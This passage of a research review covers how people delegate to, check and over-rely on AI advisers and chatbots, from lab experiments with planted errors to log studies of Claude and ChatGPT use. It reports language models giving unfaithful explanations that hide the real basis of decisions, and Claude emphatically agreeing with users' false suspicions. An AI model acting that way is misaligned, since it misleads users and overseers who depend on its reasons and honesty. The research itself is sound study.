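Over eight such dilemmas, participants most often chose the adviser that argued from their values but reached the opposite conclusion. They preferred shared reasons to a shared conclusion, by 40% to 29%. But when two advisers reached the same conclusion, people were about equally likely to choose the one that shared their reasons (31%) and the one that didn't (29%), so the preference doesn't show that they valued shared reasons whatever the conclusion. They seem to have been drawn to a challenge that started from something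 they already believed. Park and colleagues suggest that people ask for advice partly to hear an alternative.

That would help explain why disagreement did not put off more of Hüholt's participants, because people find it easier to listen to an argument against their decision when it comes from someone who respects their values.

There may be a simpler explanation, because the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what the person would do. Someone who cares more about friends than achievement may still intend to stay at home and finish her presentation, in which case the adviser that was supposed to oppose her agreed with her. A version of the study that asked people for their own decision first, as Hüholt did, would show whether this explains the result.

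The preference also faded when participants had to pick advisers for new tasks without seeing the advice first, and no adviser was a clear favourite. Participants refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% about letting one draft a message, and 38% about letting one act. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, so the rise from 12% to 38% came from the adviser's role. The drafting tasks were different, which makes the 27% harder to compare.

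People with more one-sided values refused more often when the choice was about consulting an adviser or having one draft. In the third of participants with the least one-sided values, 5% of choices were refusals to consult any adviser, compared with 17% in the third with the most one-sided values. For drafting, the figures were 16% and 41%. Refusals for acting were common in every group and had no clear link to values. These were exploratory comparisons between groups of about 40 people, so they need repeating.

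### Who asks

Personal characteristics have so far predicted whether people ask for an explanation much less well than the situation has. In Hüholt's second study, neither age, gender, attitude to AI nor algorithm aversion was consistently linked to whether people looked at explanations. Weber and colleagues asked 212 people how much they wanted explanations for various kinds of software and also found no effect of age or gender. People who liked technology wanted explanations slightly more, but the correlation was 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. The participants had an average age of 25 and came from the community around one university, so we can't conclude much about older people from the lack of an age effect. The study also measured how much people said they wanted explanations, not whether they opened them.

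The same survey found more demand for explanations from less familiar systems. On a five-point scale, demand averaged 3.6 for intelligent systems that people already used, such as search engines and online shops, and 4.3 for systems not yet in wide use, such as self-driving cars. This is another reason to expect people to ask for explanations often in an experiment about an unfamiliar car and rarely when using software they open every day.

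There is little evidence on whether people who know about AI ask it more questions, though they might be expected to ask better ones. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI judged explanations that all participants saw. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded space explorers. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons for its actions in words, one described its actions without giving reasons, and one displayed the numbers behind its choices.

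Both groups trusted the numbers too much, for different reasons, and people with an AI background were more inclined to do so. Training may therefore change which explanations people find convincing without making them more critical. Nobody in this study had to ask for an explanation, so it cannot show whether experts would open more explanations or skip those that contain only words.

There is even less evidence on how expertise in the subject of the decision affects whether people ask for an explanation. Chan and Hüholt recruited ordinary people online, not bank staff or traffic engineers. An experienced loan officer can spot an odd rating more easily, which should prompt her to ask, but she may also feel no need to. Chan's experiment on prices gives some reason to fear the second reaction, because a single relevant fact was enough to lower what people would pay for an explanation, but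 it did not compare experts with beginners.

A need for control might also lead people to ask for an explanation, just as it leads them to keep decisions for themselves. Hüholt included this need among the background measures in her first study, but together those measures did not predict who looked at an explanation. Chan tried to separate the sense of control that an explanation gives from its usefulness and from curiosity. Neither study tested the idea directly. A direct test would have to vary how much control people have over the decision and see who asks.

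Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) gave both practical and personal reasons for wanting explanations. They wanted to spot errors, expose discrimination, appeal, or learn how to improve a credit score. Some saw an explanation as a sign of respect, and some just said they were the kind of person who needs one. Most of these reasons apply to someone who is the subject of a decision, like the council's applicant. But Hüholt's participants were onlookers, and Chan's were making decisions about other people. Only the dating-site users were asking about their own results, and they had little to lose because their potential dates were fictional.

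## Experiments on whether people check AI answers and whether explanations help

When an AI's answer is wrong, someone who opens the explanation still has to notice the error and reject the answer. Researchers usually study this by making an AI system give some wrong answers on purpose and counting how many people accept them.

### How often people accept wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants solved puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others,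 with a short justification either way.

| First experiment (359 people) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

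The 79.8% acceptance rate overstates the harm, because some of these people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. A better measure is the drop in puzzles solved, from 45.8% without a chatbot to 31.5% with a wrong one. If the wrong answers affected only the people who saw them, that drop amounts to about 27 lost solutions for every 100 times someone consulted a wrong chatbot. This is still a lot of harm, but about a third of what the acceptance rate suggests.

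The chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence in their answers was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and they were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. An officer's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to which recommendations he should check.

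Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who enjoyed thinking hard or did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Biswas and colleagues found no reliable link between enjoying hard thinking and how much people delegate. This trait may matter more when people have an answer to check than when they are deciding whether to delegate.

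### Giving up "I don't know"

Checking an answer can also lead someone to conclude that they don't know. For the council officer, this would mean setting the claim aside and ringing the applicant. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model they used was almost always wrong.

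| Share of questions people declined to answer | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a: AI answers on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| Experiment 1b: the same, with recorded answers | 44% | 3% | | |
| Experiment 2: people also rate their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Experiment 3: reminders of the money at stake | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Experiment 4: AI answer appears unasked | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

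When no money was at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer. In experiment 3, this works out to an average loss over the six questions of about 3 cents for people without AI and about 36 cents for people with it.

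Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was so bad, but participants did not know how bad it was. Someone who believes an AI is right more than half the time should answer under these rules, even if she knows nothing about the film. The fall in correct answers is harder to defend, because it means people gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, though doing so would be less harmful in that case.

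### Why explanations often fail to help

In theory, an explanation should help people tell good advice from bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the early experiments that seemed to confirm this usually used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With an AI that accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad.

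Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. They were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. When the words behind the recommendation were also highlighted, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations also brought no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence for book reviews or questions from a law school entrance test.

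Explanations had two opposite effects that the averages don't show. For the beer reviews and the law questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, explanations helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a case where explanations did help. Participants had to say which exit a maze led to, with help from an AI that was wrong on one maze in five. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze, and that path went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

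The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. Solving a maze that size takes much longer than following a coloured line to see whether it hits a wall. A written list of the moves ("left, left, up, right") was tedious to check and helped no more than having no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones. These results fit the idea that people read an explanation when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort.

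Mazes are unusual, though, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and few explanations can do that. The officer can easily check that the applicant's account holds £1,900, but he still has to judge whether the money should count against her.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, neither adding an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations may still affect people's decisions, because if they make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, the two effects can cancel out.

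### Explanations written by language models

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots, whose explanations are fluent paragraphs rather than highlighted words. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested such paragraphs on 308 people. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

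The last column of the table is calculated from the first two. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way.

| What came with the AI's answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall, if the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
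| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74.2% |

Explanations again led people to accept more of both the correct and the incorrect answers. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, this would raise people's accuracy by nine percentage points, so a company that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that its explanations work. But customers who got a wrong answer would be slightly more likely to accept it.

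Explanations also made participants less likely to have follow-up questions. When the AI was right, participants had a follow-up question 71% of the time after a bare answer, compared with 28% after an answer with an explanation. The drop was nearly as large when the AI was wrong. An unrequested explanation may thus satisfy the curiosity that would have led someone to find the mistake.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which would make the share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the questions had such contradictions, so the exact difference is uncertain.

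In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which flaws people notice. They showed each of 800 participants a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in most of the reasoning and asked participants directly whether it contained one.

| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error |
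|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Leaves out something essential | 39.4% |
| Invents a detail | 66.3% |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% |

Since 15.5% reported an error where there was none, the real success rate for omissions is lower than the measured rate. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park, Deng and colleagues found in reasoning that models had produced without interference. Confident wording such as "clearly" or "without doubt" made people less likely to report an error, though it didn't make them trust the model more. Their trust mostly followed whether they agreed with its verdict.

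In the council case, the explanation for the refusal, "the account holds £1,900", is true, consistent and well worded, but it leaves out whose money it is. The officer would have to notice that a fact is missing, and nobody has asked him to look for one.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

All these experiments test whether people spot bad reasoning. An explanation can also contain good reasoning that played no part in producing the answer, and careful reading won't reveal that.

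*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* used ChatGPT to write explanations for both right and wrong answers, asking it why a given answer was correct whether or not it was. ChatGPT wrote a persuasive paragraph each time. Participants rated the justifications for wrong answers 5.51 out of 7 and those for right answers 5.52.

Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot "why did you recommend refusal?", it generates new text that fits the conversation so far, including its own recommendation. It does not look up a record of the calculations that led to the recommendation. The explanation may happen to match those calculations, but it would sound plausible even if it didn't.

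Written reasoning that comes before the answer is more likely to be faithful, because the model uses it to produce the answer. But something the model never writes down, such as the applicant's postcode, can also influence the answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites several studies that found that language models' explanations are often unfaithful. Penalising a system for stating a bad reason would not necessarily stop it from using that reason. If a council penalised its system for mentioning postcodes, the explanations might stop mentioning them while the decisions still depended on them.

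Many users don't make this distinction. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, nine people considered ChatGPT's explanations at least partly faithful to how it had reached its answers, especially when the explanations contained sources or numbered steps. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this. According to the study, users cannot reliably judge faithfulness without access to the system's internals. A deployer, unlike the applicant, can at least change one fact at a time and see whether the recommendation changes, as Mayne and colleagues' test requires.

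### Remedies and what they cost

Three experiments each measured how much a remedy reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI answers. Their tasks differed, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Remedy | Wrong answers accepted without it | With it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making people think first (*To Trust or to Think* (2021)) | 64% | 48% | People also use less of the good advice |
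| Rewards for accuracy, with immediate feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 80% | 58% | Somebody must already know the right answer |
| Links to sources, without an explanation (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | 78% | 68% | About half a minute more per question |

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it. An AI that was right 75% of the time made suggestions and explained them. To keep people from relying on the AI without thinking, the researchers used "cognitive forcing", which makes people think first, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's suggestion or wait for it to appear.

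When the AI was wrong, only 8% of people with ordinary explanations picked the right ingredient. Forcing raised this to 27%, but people without AI managed 49%. Across all meals, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% with ordinary explanations, so forcing must have lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right. Participants also found the system more complicated to use with forcing.

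Forcing therefore makes most sense where missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a good suggestion, as it might when a council refuses someone help with rent. It may also work better for people who know the subject well. The quiz experts in Gor and colleagues' study committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers, and wrong advice rarely misled them.

In an experiment by Shaw and Nave, rewards and feedback raised people's accuracy but did not make a wrong chatbot any less harmful to them. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more than twice as often as participants without rewards, and they accepted slightly more of its right ones. But the rewards and feedback had also made them better at the puzzles in general. They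 solved 64% without the chatbot and 46% when it was wrong, a loss of 19 percentage points, while participants without rewards lost 12 points.

Shaw and Nave combined rewards with feedback, so their experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money alone. With 10 cents at stake, people asked the AI for advice slightly less often, and correct answers rose from 11% to 16% in experiment 3, still well below the 27% people achieved with no AI.

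Employers could also hold people responsible for the AI recommendations they accept. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people held accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow a wrong recommendation that contradicted the evidence. A council might require its officers to justify in writing each recommendation they accept. But if the system supplies an explanation, officers can copy it. The requirement would work better if they had to name something in the file that the system had not mentioned.

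Showing people an AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that people follow fewer wrong answers when a chatbot begins with words like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the phrasing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two most likely answers on 122 questions where the model had little confidence. This helped when the model's first choice was right but did not help significantly when it was wrong. Having people answer smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers avoided this imbalance.

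Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught people which kinds of questions a language model tends to get wrong. People got better at predicting the model's errors, but people and model together did not become more accurate. Someone who knows that an answer is probably wrong may still be unable to find the right one.

Sources can supply that answer if people open them. In the experiment on factual questions, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Those who clicked may already have been more careful, and the links were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot. Adding an explanation to the sources also removed most of their benefit when the AI was wrong. A deployer that cares most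 about catching errors should therefore show the evidence first, such as the relevant page of the bank statement, and the system's argument later.

### When accepting the answer is sensible

Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a better system can be the best choice, and their results support this. In the first experiment, people solved about 51% of the puzzles overall with the chatbot, compared with 46% without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. If people treated a chatbot the same way regardless of its accuracy, having one would help them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

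If an AI is usually right, people make more mistakes by ignoring it than by trusting it. When the chatbot was right, participants with access to it still got 29% of the puzzles wrong, mostly because they had not consulted it. With a chatbot that is right on 950 of 1,000 puzzles, the rates in this experiment imply that people would fail about 275 puzzles it could have solved for them, and that its errors would lead them to fail about 7 they would have solved alone.

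Vaccaro and colleagues found the same problem more generally. When the AI was better than people, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone, but when people were better, the two together did better than either alone. In one set of experiments, the AI judged fake hotel reviews correctly 73% of the time, people 55%, and people advised by the AI 69%. With bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

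Experiments that plant errors can make over-reliance look more harmful than it is. The AI was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and almost always in Marcoccia's. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with plausible misinformation in every task. Researchers need many errors to study how people respond to them, but the results are weak evidence of how often people come to harm in ordinary use. The errors are also unusually tempting, because Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answers that the puzzles lead people to expect, and Marcoccia's questions concerned details that few people remember.

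Planted errors could also make people look more careful than they are. Someone who sees an AI fail several times in 15 minutes has reason to watch it closely, while an officer whose system has been right for weeks may stop checking. People could then accept a larger share of errors in an office than in the laboratory, even though the system makes fewer of them.

A system's better average record does not justify deferring to it on every case. If the applicant has told the officer that the money is her mother's, the system's record is a poor guide to her claim, because that record comes from claims where the bank statement contained all the relevant information.

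## Records of real use: what people hand to chatbots and agents

Chat logs can show what people hand over to AI systems for their own reasons, which experiments cannot do because the experimenter chooses the task and the stakes. The logs are private, so researchers have had to find ways to study them without reading them.

### How to study a chat without reading it

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used Clio, a method in which language models read the conversations. A small model first discards irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rates the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe" and describes what happened in each. The software then groups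 similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. The researchers see the totals and the summaries, which contain typical phrases instead of exact quotations.

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of the human ratings. This is a lenient test on a four-step scale, since a model that rates a "mild" case as "moderate" passes. Small errors also matter more when researchers are counting something rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is severe and the model wrongly marks one in 1,000 of the others as severe, the total will be about twice the true figure. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

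In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked people to donate their own records. Participants downloaded their ChatGPT or Claude history and uploaded it to a tool that used a language model to label each message. The tool returned a file of labels and dates, without the message text, which participants could inspect before deciding whether to share it. This method follows the same person for years, whereas Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately. It also produces a small and unusual sample. Of the 139 people who qualified, 52 completed the study, and anyone unwilling to upload private chats is missing.

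Both methods show what someone asked for but seldom what they did next, so they are a weaker guide to how far people rely on AI's answers. HR Dive quotes an example from Anthropic in which a user asks Claude for a full memo and then edits it herself. In the log, she seems to have handed over the whole task. Conversely, a council officer who asks for three ways to word a refusal looks careful, but may paste the first into the letter without reading the others.

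### Asking for a verdict or for help in reaching one

Cheng and colleagues studied personal questions that have no agreed right answer. They separated requests for a verdict, which they call using the AI as an "oracle", from requests for help reaching one. The examples in this table are theirs.

| What the person wants to do | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understand someone | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
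| Judge behaviour | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choose what to do | "What should my fitness goals be?" | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Express themselves | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Can you make my email more concise" |

They applied these categories to about 140,000 donated messages and 68,000 prompts from two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, and ThoughtTrace contains conversations that 1,058 people had with various chatbots in 2026. Personal questions of this kind made up 22% of the donated messages, 38% of ThoughtTrace, and 18% of the WildChat prompts that remained after a filter removed plainly impersonal ones.

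| Personal questions that asked for a verdict | WildChat | ThoughtTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone or judging behaviour | over 90% | over 90% |
| Choosing what to do | 44% | 45% |
| Expressing oneself | 56% | 52% |

The figures above 90% are probably due largely to how people normally phrase questions. Most people showing a friend a text would ask whether the sender is upset, then make up their own minds, rather than ask for "a few ways this text could be interpreted". The roughly even split over what to do is more informative, because "what should I do?" and "what are my options?" are both natural questions. People asked for options slightly more often.

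Cheng and colleagues compared each donor only with their own earlier messages and found that the odds of a personal question asking for a verdict rose by 40% a year. At that rate, someone who asked for a verdict in half of their personal questions one year would do so in about 58% the next. The number of messages donors sent also roughly doubled each year, so the number of verdicts they asked for grew even faster. However, these requests did not rise significantly as a share of all messages, partly because donors less often had the AI write personal messages for them. WildChat shows no overall rise either, though its data end in May 2024.

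Requests to interpret a person or a situation grew faster than requests for a decision, but this result is less certain. Two annotators checked 30 messages that the model had labelled as requests for an interpretation. One agreed with the label for 9 messages and the other for 14. They thought that 18 and 21 of the 30, respectively, asked for a verdict of some kind, so the overall rise in requests for a verdict is better supported than the rise in requests for an interpretation.

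In ThoughtTrace, people aged 34 and under asked for verdicts more often than older people, and men did so more often than women. Younger people also asked more often among the donors, but with only 52 people the difference was not significant.

### How well people know their own habits

Before seeing their results, the donors ranked the ways they had used AI over the past six months. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. As a group, they ranked "decide what I should do" third, but it came first in their data. They ranked getting information to make a judgement second, but it came second to last.

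Donors mostly erred by underestimating how often they asked for verdicts. When a kind of verdict was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for requests for help. The survey's wording may explain some of this gap. "Help me get more information to make a judgment" could describe almost any factual question, but the corresponding label covers only requests for different perspectives on a moral or social question.

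Nearly all the donors accepted the analysis as accurate, and about two-thirds expressed surprise. One had not expected that she had asked the AI what to think or do in 66% of her personal questions. Afterwards, 25 donors said they used AI about the right amount, 23 said they used it more than they wanted to, and 19 planned to ask for fewer verdicts. The tool may have encouraged some of this regret, because it labelled the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would like the first label applied to their requests. Nobody checked whether the donors changed their habits.

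Their reasons for bringing personal questions to AI were mostly practical. Most (81%) said it was available when they needed it, and 65% found it faster or easier than asking a person. But 58% also said it felt less judgemental. One donor said she tends to let AI decide when she is under stress or facing a big decision, and works things out for herself again when life returns to normal. If others do the same, people let AI decide most often when the consequences are greatest.

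### What prompts people to ask for a verdict

In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to take a job offer. Some knew they were talking to an AI. The others talked to an AI playing a human, which the researchers introduced as another participant. People asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages when they knew their partner was an AI, and in 11.1% when they were told it was a person. Of the 254 people told this, 68 found it hard to believe, but the difference remained significant without them. The result resembles Hüholt and Szech's finding that people hand a moral choice to an AI more readily than to a stranger.

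The two partners also behaved differently, because the AI playing a human had instructions to write like one. Comparing only each person's second message, sent after a single reply, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The gap remained in those messages, at 16.9% against 7.9%.

By the end of the conversation, people's leanings had shifted about equally in both groups, so the AI did not have more influence on the group that asked for more verdicts. Across the whole sample, people who asked for at least one verdict shifted further than those who asked for none, but people who are still undecided may be more likely both to ask and to change their minds.

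Participants who knew they were talking to an AI had described AI with a metaphor before the conversation. Those who used warmer metaphors, such as ones portraying AI as caring or supportive, were more likely to ask for a verdict. An increase in warmth of one standard deviation was associated with 55% higher odds of asking. It is unclear whether warm feelings lead people to ask or good experiences of asking produce the warm feelings.

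The AI's behaviour also affects how often people ask for a verdict. Cheng and colleagues analysed another team's three-week experiment, in which 1,015 people talked regularly to an AI that flattered them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Requests for a verdict made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering AI, 5.5% to the contradicting AI and 4.4% to the balanced one. Flattery alone therefore does not explain the difference. The flattering and contradicting versions both gave more verdicts than the balanced one, so people may ask for verdicts partly because the AI keeps offering them.

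### When handing over a personal decision can do harm

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which an AI could lead people to believe something false, or to judge or act in ways that conflict with their values. They illustrate this with a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could press her to put economic needs above the environment, although she cares more about the latter. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't reflect her position, and she could submit it because she is short of time.

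| Risk | Conversations with severe risk | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements that are not the person's own | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Actions that conflict with the person's values | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Each severe risk therefore appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a cautious figure for a large chatbot, 0.076% would still be 76,000 conversations. The figures in the last column also include cases that began with a moderate risk. They are probably too low, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to the conversation to say so, and someone who has adopted a false belief doesn't know there is anything to report.

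The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of all conversations. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses a chatbot mainly to discuss her marriage.

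When people delegated actions to Claude, they most often asked for complete scripts, especially for personal relationships. In some conversations, users came back 50 or 100 times for the next message to send to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote "It wasn't me".

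False beliefs usually arose when users brought a suspicion, such as that colleagues were spying on them, and Claude emphatically agreed. Claude seldom made up the false claim itself. Users then built on Claude's agreement and asked for more. Most of those who went on to act on such beliefs expressed no regret.

Sharma and colleagues consider deferring to an AI harmful when it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that are not really hers. By this standard, someone who sends an AI's message because it says what she meant better than she could is not harmed. They do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients defer to doctors and children to their parents, often for good reasons. Losing a skill need not be harmful either, as when people who have GPS forget how to navigate by the stars.

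This also explains why Cheng's and Sharma's figures differ so much. Cheng and colleagues count every request for a verdict, including "should I send this now?". Sharma and colleagues rate that question as mild and reserve "severe" for people who hand over many decisions in different areas of life. Most people who ask a chatbot what to do are probably much closer to the mild case than to the severe one.

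### Why the riskier conversations get better ratings

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. It remained above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they had not noticed.

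People gave these ratings without seeing a safer answer, so the ratings don't show that they prefer the riskier one. To make such a comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained models to give fewer verdicts and showed 198 people pairs of answers to the same question. People picked the less directive answer 46% of the time. When asked which answer they would choose if they wanted to form their own interpretation, they picked it 53% of the time, which is still not distinguishable from an even split. So people lean slightly towards being told, even though only 6 of the 52 donors said they wanted AI mainly to tell them what to do.

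The ratings matter because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. A chatbot trained only on thumbs-ups could learn to give verdicts and agree with users' suspicions. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and is used to guide training. On 360 invented prompts, picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common risky answers were. The training signal in this test was therefore less worrying than the raw ratings, but it would not have corrected the problem.

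In the same feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise took place over several months, which does not fit a sudden change in the model's behaviour, although Anthropic had released new models shortly before. Personal topics also became more common, but risk rose within those topics too, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

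The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 100 people rate a conversation each day, 50 of them to complain about faulty answers and 5 after a risky conversation. If better models halve the number of complaints, only 75 ratings remain, and the risky share rises from 5% to 6.7% even though there are no more risky conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributed.

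### Whole tasks and shared tasks at work

Work accounts for much of what people bring to chatbots. Anthropic tracks it in a series of reports called the Economic Index, whose dashboard distinguishes between people who collaborate with Claude and people who delegate to it. A conversation counts as automated if the user gives an order, such as "translate this document", even if they then ask for adjustments, such as a more casual tone. It counts as collaborative if the user is learning, getting feedback or developing the work with Claude.

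The first report from Anthropic's index classed 57% of use as collaborative and 43% as automated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic (2026) examined conversations from November 2025 for its January report. The collaborative share of chats had fallen and then partly recovered, to just over half. Automated use still dominated where companies' own software calls the model directly (Anthropic, 2026).

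Growth in delegation may not show up in the chat figures. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that programming work was moving out of the chat window and into more automated systems. Suppose that 57 of 100 chats are collaborative and 43 are automated. If 20 of the automated ones move to an agent, the collaborative share of chats rises from 57% to 71% (57 of 80), although nobody has changed how they work.

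Someone can also hand over a whole task that involves very few decisions. If the council officer has an AI translate a letter, nearly all the choices are already made in the original text. If he asks it to build a web page for the hardship fund, the AI has to choose the layout, the wording and what to leave out. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) therefore also rated how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 to 5. Translations and calculations scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations were among the highest. This rating is a better measure of who makes the decisions than the share of automated tasks.

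The June report found that people left more decisions to Claude Code, an agent designed for programming, than to Claude's chat and office products. This was true of 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, and the average gap was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more to Claude Code for the same kind of output. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that did so contained one human instruction.

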